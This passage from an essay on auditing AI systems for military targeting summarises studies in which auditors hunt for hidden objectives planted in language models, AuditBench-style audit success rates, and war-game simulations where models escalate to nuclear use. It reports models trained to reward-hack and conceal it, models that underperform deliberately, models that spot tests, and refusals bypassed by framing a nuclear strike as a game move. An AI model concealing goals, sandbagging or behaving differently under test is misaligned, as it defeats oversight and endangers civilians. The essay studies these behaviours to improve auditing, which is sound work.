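The newest approach is interpretability, the study of a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits these numbers into features that people can often name. If features connected with criticism of governments are active while a model discusses AI policy, an auditor has a reason to ask it more about regulation.

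### The hidden-objective experiment

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a deliberately hidden objective. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored, which is called reward hacking, and then trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri and colleagues recount. The team that failed, mentioned earlier, had no access to the model's parameters or training data.

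This was encouraging, because the teams had no rule to read and the model had learned to hide what they were looking for. But four teams and one model are too few to establish how often auditors succeed. The researchers also couldn't repeat the exercise with the same people because they now knew the answer. In a later, similar exercise by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only send queries couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

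### Success rates of automated auditors

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which researchers can restart from scratch as often as they like. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of an open language model. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was a habit of giving only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. They planted each behaviour both through invented documents and through sample conversations, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess, which produced 56 models in all.

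The investigating agent was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper that wrote many scraps of text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
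| A helper that made the model write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
| A helper that wrote the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| A change to the model's internal numbers meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The second helper worked especially well on the model that flattered Anthropic's staff. When the agent made the model write a user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent checked how the model treated people from different companies. With this helper, the agent found the flattery in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of the models with the weaker concealment training, but it rarely found it with chat alone.

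Interpretability tools helped with some models. On one version of the model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with a helper that only wrote opening words. Across all the models, no interpretability tool matched the three helpers in the table. The agent never saw the training data, which may be why access to a model's internals seems less valuable here than in the 2025 experiment.

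Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger kind. On the second group, most of the tools did worse than chat alone.

An auditor could try to make up for a low success rate by repeating the audit. If each audit had an independent 22% chance of finding the behaviour, ten would find it about 92% of the time. But the chance varies with the behaviour. Using only chat, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits and a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. Repetition helps least with the behaviours that the agent's methods are bad at finding. Ten audits also produce a hundred guesses, and a real auditor has no answer key to check them against. The attempt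 to make models more honest had a similar problem, because the models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

These percentages don't directly measure how well auditors would do on a real system. They may be too pessimistic, because stronger investigators than Haiku 4.5 now exist. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually from ordinary training.

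*How to train your model organism* (2026) used a similar method on medical models with a planted bias by race, gender or age. The auditing agent found racial bias most often and age bias least often. When the agent could only send queries, its success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the model openly used the bias in its written reasoning. This kind of auditor is therefore most likely to find a bias that the model states in its reasoning, which a model that ranks targets might never do.

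### Dispositions in simulated crises

Researchers also put language models in charge of imaginary countries to look for dispositions that nobody specified, unlike the planted behaviour in all the experiments above. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version with five models, including GPT-4, that are now several generations old. In each simulation, eight copies of one model led eight nations for 14 days and chose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

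In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three later models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides when it played a copy of itself.

| Share of appearances in which the model | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
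|---|---|---|---|
| Made nuclear signals, such as alerts | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row represents only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once. In GPT-5.2's two cases, random accidents built into the simulation escalated an already extreme choice to all-out war.

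The models could also make concessions, from minor ones to complete surrender, but none ever did, even when losing. Developers probably did not write "never concede" into a specification. Payne suggests that training may have made escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances in games without a deadline, and in all eight of its appearances in games with one. An auditor who had tested it only without deadlines would have called it restrained and missed how often it used these weapons in the other games. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

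*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with single questions instead of games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the country the model was advising and the description of the danger. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times. In the scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Recommendations to use them made up less than 2% of any model's answers.

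GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, but its results differ partly because one study counted games and the other counted answers. A model with a 2% chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so in about 20% of 11-turn games, the average length of those with a deadline. GPT-5.2 did so in all eight. The rest of the difference must come from the setting, since Payne's models played to win against an opponent that might deceive them, while Jensen's gave advice on one isolated decision. An auditor who wants to know how a model will behave in a targeting centre has to decide which setting the centre resembles more, though it may resemble neither.

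The answers also varied when only the order of the options changed. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24% of these prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a conventional or peaceful one on others. A written rule gives the same result every time, but an auditor can describe a disposition like this only as a frequency. A planner who asks once may not realise that another attempt could have produced a different answer.

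The country being advised affected the models' answers more than the wording did. Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because the two countries have different nuclear policies and a good adviser might take them into account. Deciding whether the difference is a fault requires a standard for what the models should have advised.

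### Objections to learning from games

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, argue that results like Rivera's have caused too much alarm and that calls to restrict off-the-shelf models in national security are premature. They repeated the peaceful starting scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B, and asked it to think about ways to reduce the risk of conflict before each move. Adding this instruction, which was fewer than 50 words, to a prompt of about 1,800 words cut the average escalation score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks. Reducing the randomness of the model's answers cut the score by 48%.

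Ten runs per condition with one model are weak evidence, and the score didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals. If fifty words of instructions can make a model less aggressive, other wording might make it more so, and an officer who wants faster results could add it. But the instructions are in plain language, which helps auditors. An inspector can read them as she would read a decision table, and a reviewer could treat any change to them as a modification of the system.

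Researchers who run these simulations mostly accept that the simulations can't predict real conduct. Rivera and colleagues ask readers to interpret their results in the context of their method. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they can't tell whether a model is more aggressive than an official would be. Their multiple-choice questions also left out options such as asking for more information. When they allowed "none of the above" in a small sample, models chose it in 19% of answers about escalation, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

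The framing of a question can also decide whether a model answers it. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. An auditor who asked only the direct question might record the refusal as a safeguard. But a military planner would probably ask the model to sort a list or summarise a file instead, and the model might not refuse. Recent models also often identify a prompt as a possible test, so their behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they behave in use.

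### Questioning a model thousands of times

Defenders of auditing can reply that officials are harder to examine than models. An auditor can change one sentence in a model's input and rerun it as often as her budget allows, but nobody can rerun the Australian cabinet committee's meeting on Robodebt with income averaging mentioned in the papers to see whether the ministers would have objected. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers from models, far more than any minister would agree to give. An auditor can also examine a model's internal representations, whereas an official can misstate his reasons, as two did during Robodebt.

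I think the first half of this reply has more evidence behind it than the second.

*AuditBench* showed that asking large batches of varied questions revealed far more hidden behaviours than any tool that looked inside the model. Those tools did worst on the models that were best at concealment.

An auditor could test a complete targeting system, with its real instructions and data feeds. She could add civilians to a building, as in the earlier test for a missing variable, move the building to another country, or mark its database entry as seven years old, then check whether the ranking or the brief changed. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) offers measures for such tests, including the share of a model's chosen targets that are civilian and the share that have both civilian and military uses. It tested public models and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for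 military use would behave, so an army would have to repeat the tests on its own system.

Because the model's answers vary, the auditor would record how often it gives each one. To measure the weight the model gives to civilian lives, for example, she would look for the number of civilians at which it recommends the strike half the time. To test how the model drafts legal justifications, she could submit plainly unlawful targets, such as a working hospital, and count how often it writes a justification anyway.

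### A test that would settle the dispute

A blind trial on a complete targeting system could show whether such audits work. One team would make 60 copies of the system and use several training methods to plant a disposition in 30 of them, such as giving less weight to civilians in one region. It would also train those 30 to conceal the disposition. Auditors would then examine all 60 copies without knowing which ones had it.

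The organisers would need to count false alarms as well as successes, because an auditor who flagged every copy would find all 30 planted dispositions. If the auditors found all 30 and wrongly flagged only one or two other copies, their true miss rate would probably be below about 10%, by the same arithmetic as for the 300 error-free trials. If they missed a third of the planted dispositions, a passed audit would be weak evidence that a model had no such disposition.

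Since planted dispositions may be unusually easy to find, the auditors would also have to predict behaviour that nobody had planted. Before the system entered service, they could predict how often it would rank civilian buildings as targets or leave doubts out of a brief, and seal the predictions. Investigators would later compare them with records of real use. If the auditors passed the blind trial and their predictions held across several models, this would show that values can be audited without a written rule, contrary to what the sceptics think. If they passed the trial but their predictions failed, the sceptics would be right about the systems that matter most. An army could run the blind trial now, but to test the predictions it would have to keep the records and let someone else read them.
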